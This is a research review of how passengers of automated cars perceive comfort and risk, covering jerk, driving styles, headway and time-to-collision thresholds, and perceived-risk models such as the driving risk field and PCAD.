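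This does not mean that cars should brake abruptly. When a car brakes, the deceleration that follows the initial jerk lasts for seconds, so a sharper start does not shorten the whole event in the same way. In an earlier simulator experiment that Horn and colleagues review, passengers disliked braking that began with a strong jerk lasting two seconds. Horn and colleagues also cite an average threshold of 0.53 m/s³ for noticing jerk. The second step of V1 is below this threshold, at 0.3 m/s³, so some participants may not have noticed when the actual braking began.

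According to Peng and colleagues' summary of the Delft results, comfort also depended on direction, with forward motion the most comfortable, backward motion less so and sideways motion the least. De Winkel and colleagues had predicted that backward and sideways pushes would feel worse because the seat supports the body less. The backrest pushes the passenger along when the car speeds up, but the body moves away from the backrest when the car brakes, and only the sides of the seat hold the body in place in a bend.

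Exact limits are harder to establish. De Winkel and colleagues cite a 1976 review of public transport, according to which steady accelerations of about 1.1 to 1.5 m/s² are probably acceptable and jerk above 2.9 m/s³ is probably unacceptable. They also describe research on Swedish trains in which the comfort threshold for sideways jerk was 0.42 m/s³ or 1.18 m/s³, depending on how the recordings were filtered. Filtering removes rapid fluctuations, which strongly affect jerk because it is the rate of change of acceleration. Fixed jerk limits, such as those in some software benchmarks, therefore mean little unless the filter is also specified.

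### Human-like and machine-like driving

A driving style combines braking with speed, cornering and position in the lane. In the Leeds simulator, Peng and colleagues had 24 people rate three styles for comfort and naturalness on a simulated British road with rural and village sections. Two were the recorded human drives, which the researchers called Defensive and Aggressive, and the third was the style learned by the neural network. To find the two human drivers, the researchers grouped people by how they drove, then looked for calm drivers who scored low on sensation seeking (an appetite for new and intense experiences) and fast drivers who scored high.

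The table shows odds ratios from the ratings participants gave during the rides. If a participant had a 50 per cent chance of giving the Aggressive style a high comfort rating, an odds ratio of 4 would mean an 80 per cent chance for the Defensive style.

| Comparison | Comfort | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive over machine-learned | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Defensive over Aggressive | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Aggressive over machine-learned | 1.8 | 2.6 |

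Both human styles did better than the machine-learned one, whose network planned just one second ahead, which made its speed change often. The result therefore doesn't show that people dislike machine-like driving in general. A well-tuned automated car might drive nothing like a human and still be comfortable. The Aggressive style's small advantage in comfort disappeared in the ratings participants gave after the rides.

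The comparison between the two human styles is more informative, although each was a recording of only one person. Participants found the Defensive driver clearly more comfortable to ride with, but only somewhat more natural. This difference between comfort and naturalness was greatest among the 11 participants with the higher sensation-seeking scores. They rated the Defensive style and the faster style about equally natural, meaning similarly close to their own driving, but they were still more comfortable with the Defensive style. Their odds of giving a higher comfort rating were 4.5 times as great for the Defensive style as for the faster one, compared with 3.9 times among the other 13 participants.

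Peng and colleagues later analyzed the same rides to find which movements affected these ratings. Sideways and turning motion had clear effects on comfort and naturalness, while speeding up and braking mattered less. This fits the Delft finding about sideways pushes, but the road was winding, so passengers had more bends than emergency stops to judge.

### Replaying the participant's own driving

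Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, tested familiarity more directly in the same simulator. Their 24 participants first drove the road themselves. Later they rode in a car that replayed their own drive, but they weren't told this. They also rode with three other controllers. Two, called Slow and Fast, imitated the speeds and lane positions of 35 earlier drivers, and the third, called Conventional, followed the centre of the lane. Participants judged these rides with yes/no buttons.

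The replay received the most positive responses, an average of 0.70 button presses for each road situation, compared with about 0.59 for Slow and 0.56 for Fast. Overall, only the difference between the replay and Fast was statistically significant. The researchers left Conventional out of this comparison because they had removed parked cars and roadworks from its route, as it couldn't steer around them. They also excluded one participant who pressed the buttons far more often than anyone else.

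People liked replays of their own driving even though they were less smooth than the artificial controllers. The replays had an average sideways jerk of 0.64 m/s³, compared with 0.41 for Fast and 0.29 for Slow. Familiarity may have made the rougher motion easier to accept, or human drivers may be better at passing a parked car than those controllers were. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody rode in a replay of a stranger's drive. In the other Leeds experiment, the Defensive recording was a stranger's drive, and it was the most comfortable of the three styles.

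Slow was cautious in some respects, but it drove closer to the edge of the road than Fast did, and on urban roads it received about twice as many negative responses as the replay. It had particular trouble with parked cars and pedestrian refuges (islands where people wait while crossing). Fast did worst on sharp, narrow bends, especially between high hedges. A passenger who wants a gentler ride may therefore want both lower speed in bends and more distance from parked cars, and a controller that provides only one can still be unpleasant.

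Responses again differed with sensation seeking. Among the quarter of participants with the lowest scores, Fast received 0.32 negative presses per situation and Slow received 0.18, a significant difference. Among the quarter with the highest scores, Fast received slightly fewer negative presses than Slow, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Each result depends on only about six people, because the 23 participants were divided into four groups.

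### Should a car copy its rider?

One proposal is that an automated car should imitate the person it carries. A familiar style is easier to predict, and a passenger who knows when the car will brake is less likely to be alarmed. The preference for replays supports this, as does the later analysis by Peng and colleagues, which compared each automated ride with the participant's own manual drive on the same stretch of road. The closer the two were in speed, jerk along the direction of travel, position in the lane and turning, the more comfortable and natural the ride felt. The machine-learned style may explain part of this effect, because its frequent speed changes would have made it both unpleasant and unlike most people's driving.

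The opposing proposal is that a car should drive more gently than its rider does. Unlike passengers, drivers know what they are about to do and can brace themselves, so a manoeuvre that feels normal to a driver may feel rough to a passenger.

Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, examined both ideas on a motorway near Stuttgart. Their 42 participants were Mercedes-Benz employees who did not work on driver-assistance systems. Each drove half of a 71-kilometre route as usual and the other half as they would want an automated car to drive. They then rode the whole route as passengers in a Mercedes S-Class. The researchers presented the car as conditionally automated, meaning its driver would not need to watch the road constantly, but a safety driver was supervising ordinary assistance systems, which were active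 about 76 per cent of the time.

To compare driving styles, the researchers scored every drive from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive). The score combined top speed, typical time headway, how often the headway fell below one second and how often the driver exceeded the speed limit. The automated car kept to the speed limit and averaged 0.18. Its style was similar to that of 23 participants and more defensive than that of the other 19, so nobody rode in a car that drove more aggressively than they did.

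Participants rated comfort and safety in individual situations from −3 to +3. Comfort averaged 2.26 among those whose own driving style resembled the car's and 1.83 among the more aggressive drivers. The researchers reported this difference as highly significant, but their test probably overstates the certainty because it treated every rating as independent, even though each person gave about 60 on average. The correlation between comfort and the difference in styles was also very weak (0.09, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

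The difference may have another cause. Everyone rode in the same car, which drove defensively, so the participants whose style matched it were the calm drivers, who might rate any car higher. To test whether matching matters, the researchers would also have needed a car that drove briskly, to see whether brisk drivers preferred it and calm drivers didn't.

It is also unclear which driving style participants wanted. When they demonstrated how an automated car should drive, their average score was 0.36, almost the same as for their normal driving (0.38), which supports having the car imitate its passenger's driving. But afterwards, 26 of the 42 chose the defensive car's style as the one they preferred or as one of several they would accept. They may have changed their minds after experiencing it, or they may have found it hard to show, while driving, what they would want as passengers.

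Participants also described their own driving as more dynamic when they imagined how a passenger would see it. Vasile and colleagues suggest that an automated car may therefore have to drive more gently than its rider does for the ride to feel the same. Consistent with this, earlier research they cite found that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive, regardless of how they actually drive. If so, a car that copied their actual driving would disappoint people who drive more aggressively than they think.

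For calm drivers, the two proposals recommend nearly the same driving style, so only results from brisk drivers can show which is better. The Leeds experiment with the two human recordings is the more direct test because it included both fast and calm styles. High sensation seekers found the calm one more comfortable. That group had only 11 people, but the result makes gentle driving the better default. The motorway results suggest that brisk drivers may enjoy gentle driving less than others, although they still rated the defensive car well above neutral.

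Copying a person's driving style is also impossible where it includes speeding. Some complaints were about the car's choice of lane rather than how it moved. Participants who did not choose the defensive car's style rated its lane choice at an average of −1.21 for comfort, compared with 0.21 among those who did. Some, for example, wanted the car to move left and go faster. A car could change lanes sooner for an impatient passenger without braking harder or breaking the speed limit.

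Preferences also differed by age in an earlier simulator experiment that Peng and colleagues describe. Drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred a replay of their own driving, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred the faster style of younger people. Older people may drive slowly to compensate for slower reactions, which they don't need to do as passengers. The older group's preference is a problem for both proposals, because they wanted neither their own style nor a gentler one.

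### Does a smoother ride feel safer?

Most of these experiments measured comfort, and a more comfortable ride does not necessarily feel safer. On the German motorway, the difference between the car's driving style and the participant's own did not correlate with safety ratings. Sixty-eight per cent of these ratings were at the maximum, so the scale could hardly have shown an improvement.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, found that people rated partly automated drives with more jerk as less safe (coefficient −0.22, p = 0.01). The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower vehicles on a two-way road. The car held its speed at 50 km/h and shared the steering with them. In every automated run, it silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the participant had to prevent the crash. After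 each run, participants rated how safe they had felt from 1 to 10.

The simulator did not move, so the participants can't have been reacting to the feeling of jerk. Since the car's speed was fixed, the jerk came mainly from steering. A frightening moment could make someone steer sharply and also give a low safety rating, even if the sharp steering had no effect on how safe they felt. The statistical model accounted for how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist, but not for near misses with oncoming cars.

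George and colleagues had not predicted the link between jerk and feeling less safe, and they present it as a hypothesis for future experiments. They tested 63 possible links between seven ratings and nine measures of driving, and did not correct for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about three of the 63 would appear significant by chance alone. To find out whether jerk itself makes people feel less safe, researchers would have to vary it in a moving vehicle while keeping the traffic the same.

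## Do safety ratings follow gaps and time-to-collision?

How close a car comes to hitting something is a more obvious clue to how safe the ride feels than jerk, which is at best an indirect one. If felt risk followed a single measure of closeness, such as headway or time-to-collision, developers could calculate it from the car's sensor data and would rarely need to ask passengers.

### Following another car

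Steady car following is the simplest test, because the distance is almost the only thing that varies. In *Car-following in self-, assisted-, and autonomous driving*, Siebert (2017) put 33 students in a stationary simulator, where they steered while the system held the car at a fixed headway behind another car. Each of the 24 one-minute drives combined one of eight headways, from 0.5 to 4 seconds, with a speed of 50, 100 or 150 km/h. After each drive, participants rated risk, difficulty, effort and comfort from 1 to 7.

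The ratings barely changed as headway fell from 4 to 2 seconds, then got steadily worse as it fell further. Siebert fitted separate straight lines to the long and short headways. Headway explained 37 to 52 per cent of the variation in risk ratings between 2 and 0.5 seconds, depending on speed. Between 4 and 2.5 seconds, it explained 1 per cent at the two lower speeds and 5 per cent at 150 km/h. On a separate scale with a word for each level, participants on average rated a headway of one second "unpleasant" and half a second "dangerous" at all three speeds.

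An earlier experiment by Lewis-Evans and two colleagues found the same pattern at 50 km/h. Siebert takes this pattern as support for Summala's view that people feel no risk until something breaches their safety margin. At four seconds, 18 to 24 of the 33 participants reported no risk, depending on speed, but the rest reported some. The lowest possible rating was "no risk", so even if the feeling of risk faded gradually with distance, ratings would level off once most people had reached that point.

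To locate the change more exactly, Siebert gave 38 people a different task. As the headway shrank or grew, 18 of them said "now" when the distance started or stopped feeling risky, and the other 20 did so when it started or stopped feeling comfortable. The headway changed in steps of half a second, and then in steps of a tenth of a second around the point where the participant had reacted.

| Speed | Risk threshold | Comfort threshold | Risk threshold as a distance |
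|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.91 s | 1.71 s | 26 m |
| 100 km/h | 1.93 s | 1.65 s | 54 m |
| 150 km/h | 1.82 s | 1.71 s | 76 m |

The thresholds are almost the same at every speed when measured in seconds, but in metres they nearly triple between 50 and 150 km/h. A 26-metre gap is just short enough to start feeling risky at 50 km/h, but at 150 km/h it is a headway of only about 0.6 seconds, well below the threshold. Headway is therefore the better measure for comparing speeds. People differed widely, with standard deviations of 0.55 to 0.73 seconds, so a car that followed at the average threshold would be too close for roughly half its passengers. Each person was fairly consistent, though, with thresholds at different speeds correlating at about 0.83.

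This second experiment can't show whether felt risk has a threshold, because Siebert told participants to report one. Participants also reported risk at longer headways when the gap was shrinking than when it was growing. They may have anticipated the change, since every sequence started at a headway of either 4 or 0.5 seconds.

The first experiment is better evidence, and it suggests that felt risk stays the same at gaps above about two seconds and rises as gaps shrink below that. This doesn't necessarily contradict the video experiment by Fuller and colleagues, in which felt risk rose steadily with speed, starting from the lowest speeds. Every increase in speed makes driving harder, but lengthening a gap beyond two seconds may hardly make following another car any easier.

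The exact numbers probably don't apply to real roads. Siebert cites observations of drivers who mostly stay one to two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and research suggesting that gaps seem more critical in a simulator than on the road.

In a third experiment, participants rode in a simulated fully self-driving car and rated their comfort with a lever. They preferred longer headways in fog or behind a truck than behind an ordinary car in clear weather. At higher speeds they accepted shorter headways, which had not happened in the first two experiments. So even in steady following, the same headway can feel different depending on what people can see and whether they are steering.

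### A car merges and brakes

He, Stapel and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, studied more dangerous moments. Twenty-five people sat in a stationary simulator at Delft University of Technology and supervised a partly automated car travelling at 100 km/h. Another car came off a ramp, passed the automated car and moved into its lane 5, 15 or 25 metres ahead. As the merging car's centre crossed the lane marking, the car in front of it braked to 60 km/h at 2, 5 or 8 m/s², so the merging car had to brake too.

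Each of the nine combinations occurred twice, for a total of 18 merging events. In two other events, the car ahead braked hard without any merging. After each event, the experimenter asked, "How dangerous do you think was the previous event?" and participants answered on a scale from 0 to 10. These ratings, averaged over participants, correlated at 0.98 with the peak force on the steering-wheel button during each event.

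The researchers left out three participants whose cars had almost touched the one ahead, and 12 outlying ratings. They fitted this equation to the remaining 428:

R = 9.384 − 2.473 ln(g) − 0.038 Y − 0.201 B + 0.470 F

R is the predicted rating, g is the smallest gap in metres during the event, and ln is the natural logarithm. Y is the number of years the participant had held a driving licence, and F is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. B is the braking of the merging car, entered as a negative number (−2, −5 or −8 m/s²). Its coefficient is also negative, so harder braking raises the rating. Braking at 8 m/s² adds 0.201 × 8 = 1.6 points. Entering +8 instead of −8 would make the rating 3.2 points too low.

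Suppose a man who has had a licence for ten years experiences a smallest gap of 10 metres and braking of 5 m/s². His predicted rating is 9.384 − 5.694 − 0.380 + 1.005, or about 4.3.

Halving the gap always raises the rating by 2.473 × ln(2), or 1.7 points, because ln(g/2) = ln(g) − ln(2). The increase is the same whether the gap shrinks from 20 metres to 10 or from 10 to 5. The man's predicted rating would be 2.6 at 20 metres and 6.0 at 5 metres. Losing one metre therefore matters more when the cars are close, adding about 0.5 points at 5 metres but only 0.1 at 20 metres.

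| Change | Effect on the predicted rating |
|---|---|
| Smallest gap halves | +1.7 |
| Merging car brakes at 8 instead of 2 m/s² | +1.2 |
| Ten more years with a licence | −0.4 |
| Participant is a woman instead of a man | +0.5 |

The logarithmic equation covers only headways short enough for people to feel risk, so it doesn't conflict with Siebert's finding that perceived risk stays flat at longer headways. Even in the mildest Delft events, the headway fell to about 0.85 seconds, well below the point at which Siebert's participants began to feel risk. In their later paper on computational models, He and colleagues restrict the equation to gaps under 33 metres, which is a headway of 1.2 seconds at 100 km/h.

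Beyond that range, the predicted rating soon reaches zero, the bottom of the scale. For a man with 19 years' driving experience, close to the participants' average, and braking of 2 m/s², this happens at a gap of 39 metres, or 1.4 seconds. Nobody tested gaps that long at Delft, but the calculation shows how a smooth curve can look like a threshold when the scale stops at zero.

### How much does the gap explain?

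The smallest gap alone explained 40 per cent of the variation in individual ratings, and all four terms together explained 49 per cent. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each event, that figure rose to 94 per cent, because averaging over 22 people removes most of the differences between them and much of the inconsistency in each person's ratings. The equation's typical error was 0.4 points for an event's average rating but 1.8 points for one person's rating of one event. It is therefore much better at predicting how a group will rate a merge than how a particular passenger will feel.

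Even the 94 per cent is probably too favourable, because the researchers fitted the equation to the same ratings and used only ten kinds of event. When they compared the equation with data from a repeat of the experiment with five people, the correlation was 0.66 and the typical error rose to 2.4 points, although three of the five had already taken part in the original.

The effects of gender and experience are less certain than the effect of the gap. Only six women took part. Years with a licence correlated at 0.96 with age, so age rather than experience may explain why more experienced people gave lower ratings. The regression also treated all the ratings as independent, although each person gave about 20.

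The experiment can't show which measure of closeness people respond to, either. Replacing the gap with headway or TTC made the fit only slightly worse, because the logarithms of the three measures correlated at 0.92 to 0.97. The participants' car always approached at about the same speed, so a gap in metres was nearly equivalent to a headway in seconds. The difference matters at other speeds, because the equation gives a 15-metre gap the same rating in slow city traffic as on a motorway, which Siebert's thresholds contradict.

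Trust in the automation varied with much the same measures as perceived risk, and the average ratings of the two correlated at −0.92 across events. But after allowing for TTC and braking, participants trusted the car about 0.4 points more the second time they met an event, so ratings can change with experience even when the physical situation stays the same.

In the Leeds simulator, physical measures explained much less. For each stretch of road, Peng and colleagues took the peak values of seven motion measures and one distance measure, the car's position relative to the centre of the road. They compared these with comfort and naturalness ratings from −5 to +5. A one-standard-deviation increase in peak sideways acceleration lowered comfort by 0.93 points and naturalness by 0.81. The car's position had no significant effect on either.

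Together, the eight measures explained 11 per cent of the variation in comfort and 10 per cent in naturalness. Also accounting for which participant gave the rating and which driving style they experienced raised these figures to 47 and 32 per cent.

This doesn't show that passengers ignore distance, because the road had parked cars but no moving traffic, so the researchers had no headway or TTC to include. How much of the variation in ratings a measure explains also depends on how much the measure itself varies. The Delft researchers varied the initial gap from 5 to 25 metres. In a study where the car always kept the same gap, the gap would explain none of the variation in ratings.

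### When should the car start braking?

TTC is most useful when a car is approaching something in its path, and people may be able to sense it directly. An object of width w at distance d fills a visual angle of about w/d. As the car approaches, the object's image grows at a relative rate equal to the closing speed divided by the distance, which is 1/TTC. At a TTC of three seconds, that rate is one-third per second. Psychologists call this growth looming, and a person can notice it without knowing the distance or the speed.

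In the junction experiment by Stange and colleagues, participants chose when the car started to brake. In some trials they pressed a button at the moment they considered ideal, and in others at the last moment they considered safe enough.

| Speed | Ideal moment | Last acceptable moment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.7 s (39 m) | 3.3 s (27 m) |
| 50 km/h | 4.5 s (63 m) | 3.0 s (41 m) |

The chosen distances were more than 50 per cent longer at the higher speed, but the times-to-collision (TTC) were nearly the same. Passengers therefore seem to have judged the time remaining rather than the distance. TTC still depended slightly on the car's speed, on whether the other person was walking or cycling, and on which side that person came from. Whether passengers sat in the driver's seat or the passenger seat made no significant difference.

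Waiting until the last acceptable moment also felt riskier. At 50 km/h, perceived risk on the eight-level scale averaged 1.6 for the ideal moment and 3.3 for the last acceptable one, a little worse than "medium unpleasant".

Braking at a fixed TTC means braking harder at higher speeds. The distance is speed × TTC, so the required deceleration is speed ÷ (2 × TTC). Braking at the ideal moment requires 0.9 m/s² at 30 km/h and 1.5 m/s² at 50 km/h. Braking at the last acceptable moment requires 2.3 m/s² at 50 km/h. The actual decelerations were somewhat higher because the car had to stop at a line before it reached the person crossing. Participants who could feel the braking in a moving car might want it to begin earlier at 50 km/h.

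### The same gap from another position

Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal (2022), in *Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, used drone recordings of German motorways to test whether a driver's sense of safety depends only on the gap to another car, or also on whether that car is in front or behind. They assumed that drivers change lanes only when they feel safe, so instead of collecting ratings, they measured the distance between the two cars as the one changing lanes began to cross the lane marking.

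They found 1,546 lane changes that followed an overtake, with no other traffic close by. In 714 of them, the faster car moved back in front of the car it had passed. In the other 832, the slower car moved out behind the faster one.

| Average at the start of the lane change | Faster car moves in front | Slower car moves out behind |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 17.3 m | 10.7 m |
| Headway of the rear car | 0.62 s | 0.38 s |
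| Speed difference | 6.4 m/s | 5.1 m/s |

Drivers left about 60 per cent more space when the other car was behind them. Time-to-collision can't explain this, because the car in front was always faster, so the two were not on course to collide.

The drivers may also have chosen their gaps for reasons other than safety. A driver moving out to overtake may be in more of a hurry than one returning to the slower lane. The gap was growing by 5 or 6 metres every second, so waiting little more than a second would have added the 6.5 metres. The researchers mention that curved mirrors distort distance, though not by enough to explain the whole difference. The recordings are therefore good evidence that acceptable gaps depend on the manoeuvre, but weaker evidence about how safe the drivers felt.

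The physical measures also gave conflicting results. Siebert's participants called a steady headway of half a second dangerous, but the drivers in Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal's study chose even shorter headways while the gap was growing. The researchers also calculated how far apart the cars would be if both braked to a stop and the rear driver reacted after one second. The average was 50 metres when the faster car moved in front and 31 metres when the slower car moved out, so neither manoeuvre looked dangerous by this measure.

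Wang, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Truck Driver Behavior to Design Different Lane Change Styles*, had twelve professional truck drivers rate the safety of aggressive, medium and conservative automated lane changes in a simulator. The styles differed in how much distance the truck kept from others. From inside the truck changing lanes, the drivers rated them 2.9, 3.1 and 3.8 out of 5, respectively. From the truck behind, the ratings were 3.6, 3.8 and 3.8, which did not differ significantly.

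Gap size may be a reason as well as position. Participants inside the vehicle experienced the aggressive style with a 45-metre gap between the trucks in the next lane and the conservative style with a 65-metre gap. When Wang and colleagues compared all three styles from behind, the gap was always 65 metres, so participants had less of a difference to notice.

### Where time-to-collision fails

In Siebert's first experiment, both cars always travelled at the same speed, so TTC was infinite in every drive, but participants' ratings ranged from "no risk" to "dangerous". Using 1/TTC avoids the infinite values, but it is zero at every headway, so it can't explain the ratings either. It is better to combine 1/TTC with headway, because the headway term still rises as the gap shrinks when speeds are equal. Siebert and colleagues cite earlier work by Kondoh and colleagues that modelled felt risk in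 car following from both measures.

TTC also leaves out sideways motion, which matters for parked cars as well as for cut-ins. An automated car that will pass a parked car safely is not on a collision course, so it has no TTC, yet passengers in one of the Leeds experiments disliked a controller that drove close to the edge of the road. Calculating TTC from the distance ahead alone would instead make some safe passes look dangerous. At 50 km/h, a parked car 28 metres ahead would have a TTC of two seconds even if the automated car will pass it with plenty of room.

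A passenger may also worry about what the other driver could do, which TTC does not account for. Suppose an automated car is 15 metres behind another, with both travelling at 100 km/h. TTC is infinite because the gap is not closing. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s² and the automated car does not react for one second, the gap shrinks to 11 metres and the closing speed reaches 8 m/s. TTC is now 1.4 seconds, so the passenger had good reason to be uneasy before the braking began.

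Headway is more useful here because it shows how long the automated car has to respond if the car ahead brakes, but it doesn't show how likely the car ahead is to brake. In Siebert's third experiment, fog and trucks changed neither headway nor TTC, but people still wanted more distance, perhaps because they could see less of what might make the vehicle ahead brake. Similarly, a passenger may want the car to slow down in case a pedestrian at the kerb steps out, even though the pedestrian is not in the car's path and so has no TTC.

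## Can a model predict how risky a ride will feel?

Headway and time-to-collision don't account for a parked car beside the lane or for what another driver might do next. Some researchers have therefore built models that combine several factors, such as distance in two dimensions, speed and the possible movements of other road users. A developer with an accurate model could estimate how risky a manoeuvre will feel before anyone rides through it.

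### The driving risk field

In 1938, the psychologist James Gibson and his co-author Laurence Crooks described driving as steering through a "field of safe travel", made up of the paths a car can take unimpeded. They drew this field for various road situations but did not measure it. In *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) measured something similar, which they called the driver's risk field.

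Eight people drove a stationary simulator at a constant 25 m/s along a straight, empty road. In each trial, a low obstacle 25 centimetres wide appeared at one of 77 positions, between 25 and 175 metres ahead and up to about two metres to either side. As soon as they saw it, participants answered the question "How much steering do you think you need, at this moment?" with any number from zero upwards. The simulator also recorded how far they turned the wheel in the first second. Each person completed 308 trials, four for every position.

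At 70 of the 77 positions, the car would have missed the obstacle by driving straight. All eight participants still responded to obstacles beyond the width of the car, so the area that drivers want to keep clear is wider than the car. The outline of this area looked more like an hourglass than the shape Kolekar and colleagues had expected, which widened steadily with distance.

The model built on these results gives every point on the road ahead a felt probability that something will happen there. On a straight road, the formula is:

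p = s (x − v t)² × exp(−y² ÷ 2σ²), with σ = m x + c

Here x is the distance ahead, y is the distance to the side, v is the car's speed and t is how many seconds ahead the driver looks. The constant s sets how steeply the field falls with distance, while m and c set its width. The width grows at a constant rate with distance ahead, so the formula doesn't reproduce the hourglass. The formula also works only up to the look-ahead distance, v × t, because beyond that the squared term starts to rise again.

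The table shows p for the constants that the Delft researchers later used on a test track (s = 0.04, t = 3 seconds, m = 0.0055, c = 0.75).

| Point | p at 10 m/s | p at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m straight ahead | 4 | 25 |
| 10 m straight ahead | 16 | 49 |
| 10 m ahead, 1.5 m to the side | 2.8 | 8.6 |

These values are well above 1, so p is a relative weight rather than a true probability. The model estimates perceived risk by multiplying p at each point by the severity of hitting whatever is there, then adding up the results. On the test track, the researchers set the severity at 0 for the road, 500 for the ground beside it and 5,000 for a parked vehicle, so a parked vehicle adds ten times as much risk as roadside ground would at the same point.

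Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, connected the field to a controller that keeps the estimated risk below a threshold, much as Summala thought drivers do. The simulated car's driving agreed with published observations of people in seven situations, including bends, overtaking and oncoming traffic. This supports the model as a description of how people drive, but doesn't show that its risk estimates match what people feel.

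*A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk* (Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model could predict perceived risk in a real automated Nissan Leaf. Eight Nissan test drivers each rode 12 automated laps of a track and commented aloud on the driving. Nissan's safety committee ruled out a hand-held rating device because the drivers had to be able to take over at any time. The researchers counted a stretch of track as risky if the driver said so or took over.

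The model's estimates matched this measure very closely in bends (r² = 0.98) and moderately well beside a parked van (r² = 0.59). The van stood outside the lane, so time-to-collision would not have registered it. The researchers had tuned the model to a test driver's steering, speed and lane position, so the passengers' comments were a fair test of it. But they used the same constants for all eight people to combine their results, and professional test drivers may be alarmed by different things than ordinary passengers are.

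The field's main weakness is that it doesn't account for how other vehicles are moving. A car 15 metres ahead gets the same value whether it is keeping pace or braking hard.

### How hard would a collision be to avoid?

A 2023 model by He and colleagues, called potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD), includes that motion. It follows Fuller's idea that the feeling of risk reflects the difficulty of the driving task. The model measures difficulty as the smallest change in the car's velocity that would take it off a collision course. Because velocity includes direction, the change can come from braking, steering or both.

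The first step is to decide which velocities are safe. Another vehicle is on a collision course if it is getting closer while staying in the same direction as seen from the car, a sign that pilots also use to spot an approaching aircraft. Every velocity that avoids this combination is safe. The basic formula is:

R = A × W, where A = |v_safe − v| and W = (speed ÷ reference speed)^α

Here v is the car's current velocity and v_safe is the nearest safe velocity. W raises the risk at higher speeds because a crash would be worse. With the published values for motorway merging (α = 0.52 and a reference speed of 100 km/h), W is 1 at 100 km/h and 0.70 at 50 km/h.

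Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h, 50 metres behind another at 30 km/h. It could avoid a collision by slowing by 8.3 m/s or by moving sideways. The gap takes six seconds to close, so if both cars are 1.8 metres wide, the car behind needs to move 1.8 metres sideways in that time. This takes a sideways speed of only 0.3 m/s, so A is 0.3.

For a vehicle straight ahead, A is therefore roughly the car's width divided by the time-to-collision. On its own it would have the same flaw as TTC when two cars travel at the same speed. PCAD corrects this by replacing each vehicle's actual velocity with a perceived one:

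perceived velocity = actual velocity + acceleration × a short time + allowance for uncertainty

The allowance represents what might go wrong, such as the car ahead braking suddenly or the automated car controlling its speed imprecisely. The model always applies it in the dangerous direction, as if the two vehicles were moving towards each other. The last row of the table assumes a total allowance of 5 m/s.

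| Situation | Closing speed in the model | A |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m behind a car that is 30 km/h slower | 8.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 10 m behind the same car | 8.3 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 15 m behind a car at equal speed, no allowance | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m behind a car at equal speed, with allowance | 5 m/s | 0.6 m/s |

The published version of the model includes only one other vehicle, so in this example a gentle swerve counts as an easy escape even if the next lane is full. He and colleagues suggest adding up the difficulty for several vehicles or finding a velocity that is safe for all of them.

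Acceleration also matters less in practice than the formula suggests. When the researchers fitted the model to the merging data, the "short time" for the other vehicle was 0.01 seconds. With that value, even braking at 8 m/s² changes that vehicle's perceived speed by only 0.08 m/s, too little for a passenger to notice.

### Which model fits best?

He and colleagues compared PCAD with three other models. One was their earlier regression for merging cars, which uses the gap and the other car's braking. The others were the driving risk field and a probabilistic field that multiplies the chance of a collision by its energy. They used 414 ratings from the Delft merging experiment and 2,496 from the experiment with 77 obstacle positions, all rescaled to a scale of 0 to 10.

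| Model | Merging: typical error | Merging: R² | Obstacles: typical error | Obstacles: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAD | 2.25 | 0.90 | 2.27 | 0.90 |
| Merging regression | 2.18 | 0.90 | 3.20 | 0.38 |
| Probabilistic field | 2.76 | 0.90 | 3.34 | 0.50 |
| Driving risk field | 2.58 | 0.67 | 2.17 | 0.90 |

The errors are for individual ratings, while R² is for averages over each type of event, which are much easier to predict. The regression and the risk field each had the smallest error on the data used to develop it. PCAD's error was close to the smallest on both datasets. The regression responds only to objects straight ahead, so it detected just 9 per cent of the obstacles.

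Without the allowance for uncertainty, PCAD's R² fell from 0.90 to 0.58 for merging and to 0.81 for the obstacles. This is good evidence that people respond to what might happen as well as to what is happening.

The researchers also fitted each model to one experiment and tested it on the other. PCAD's R² was 0.79 for merging and 0.90 for the obstacles, compared with 0.00 and 0.42 for the risk field. PCAD therefore depends less than the risk field on being tuned to a particular situation.

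However, PCAD's success with the obstacles is less impressive than it looks, because participants there said how much steering they needed, and PCAD calculates how much the car's velocity must change. The two measures should agree even if neither has much to do with fear. Only the merging experiment tested perceived risk directly, and there the simple regression did just as well in a tiny fraction of the computing time.

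### Two thousand people rate motorway clips

Neither experiment included more than 25 people, and the merging experiment covered little more than one manoeuvre. For *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected far more data by showing computer-generated videos to people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The videos showed 105 motorway events from the position of someone using an automated car.

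| Type of event | Number of events |
|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | 27 |
| Another car merges in front, then brakes hard | 27 |
| A car in the next lane moves over, sometimes hesitating or turning back | 24 |
| The automated car itself merges into traffic | 27 |

Within each type, the researchers varied settings such as the initial gap (5, 15 or 25 metres), the speed (80, 100 or 120 km/h) and the strength of braking (2, 5 or 8 m/s²). They cut each event into five or six clips of six seconds. After every clip, participants rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10. Each participant rated 84 clips from 16 events.

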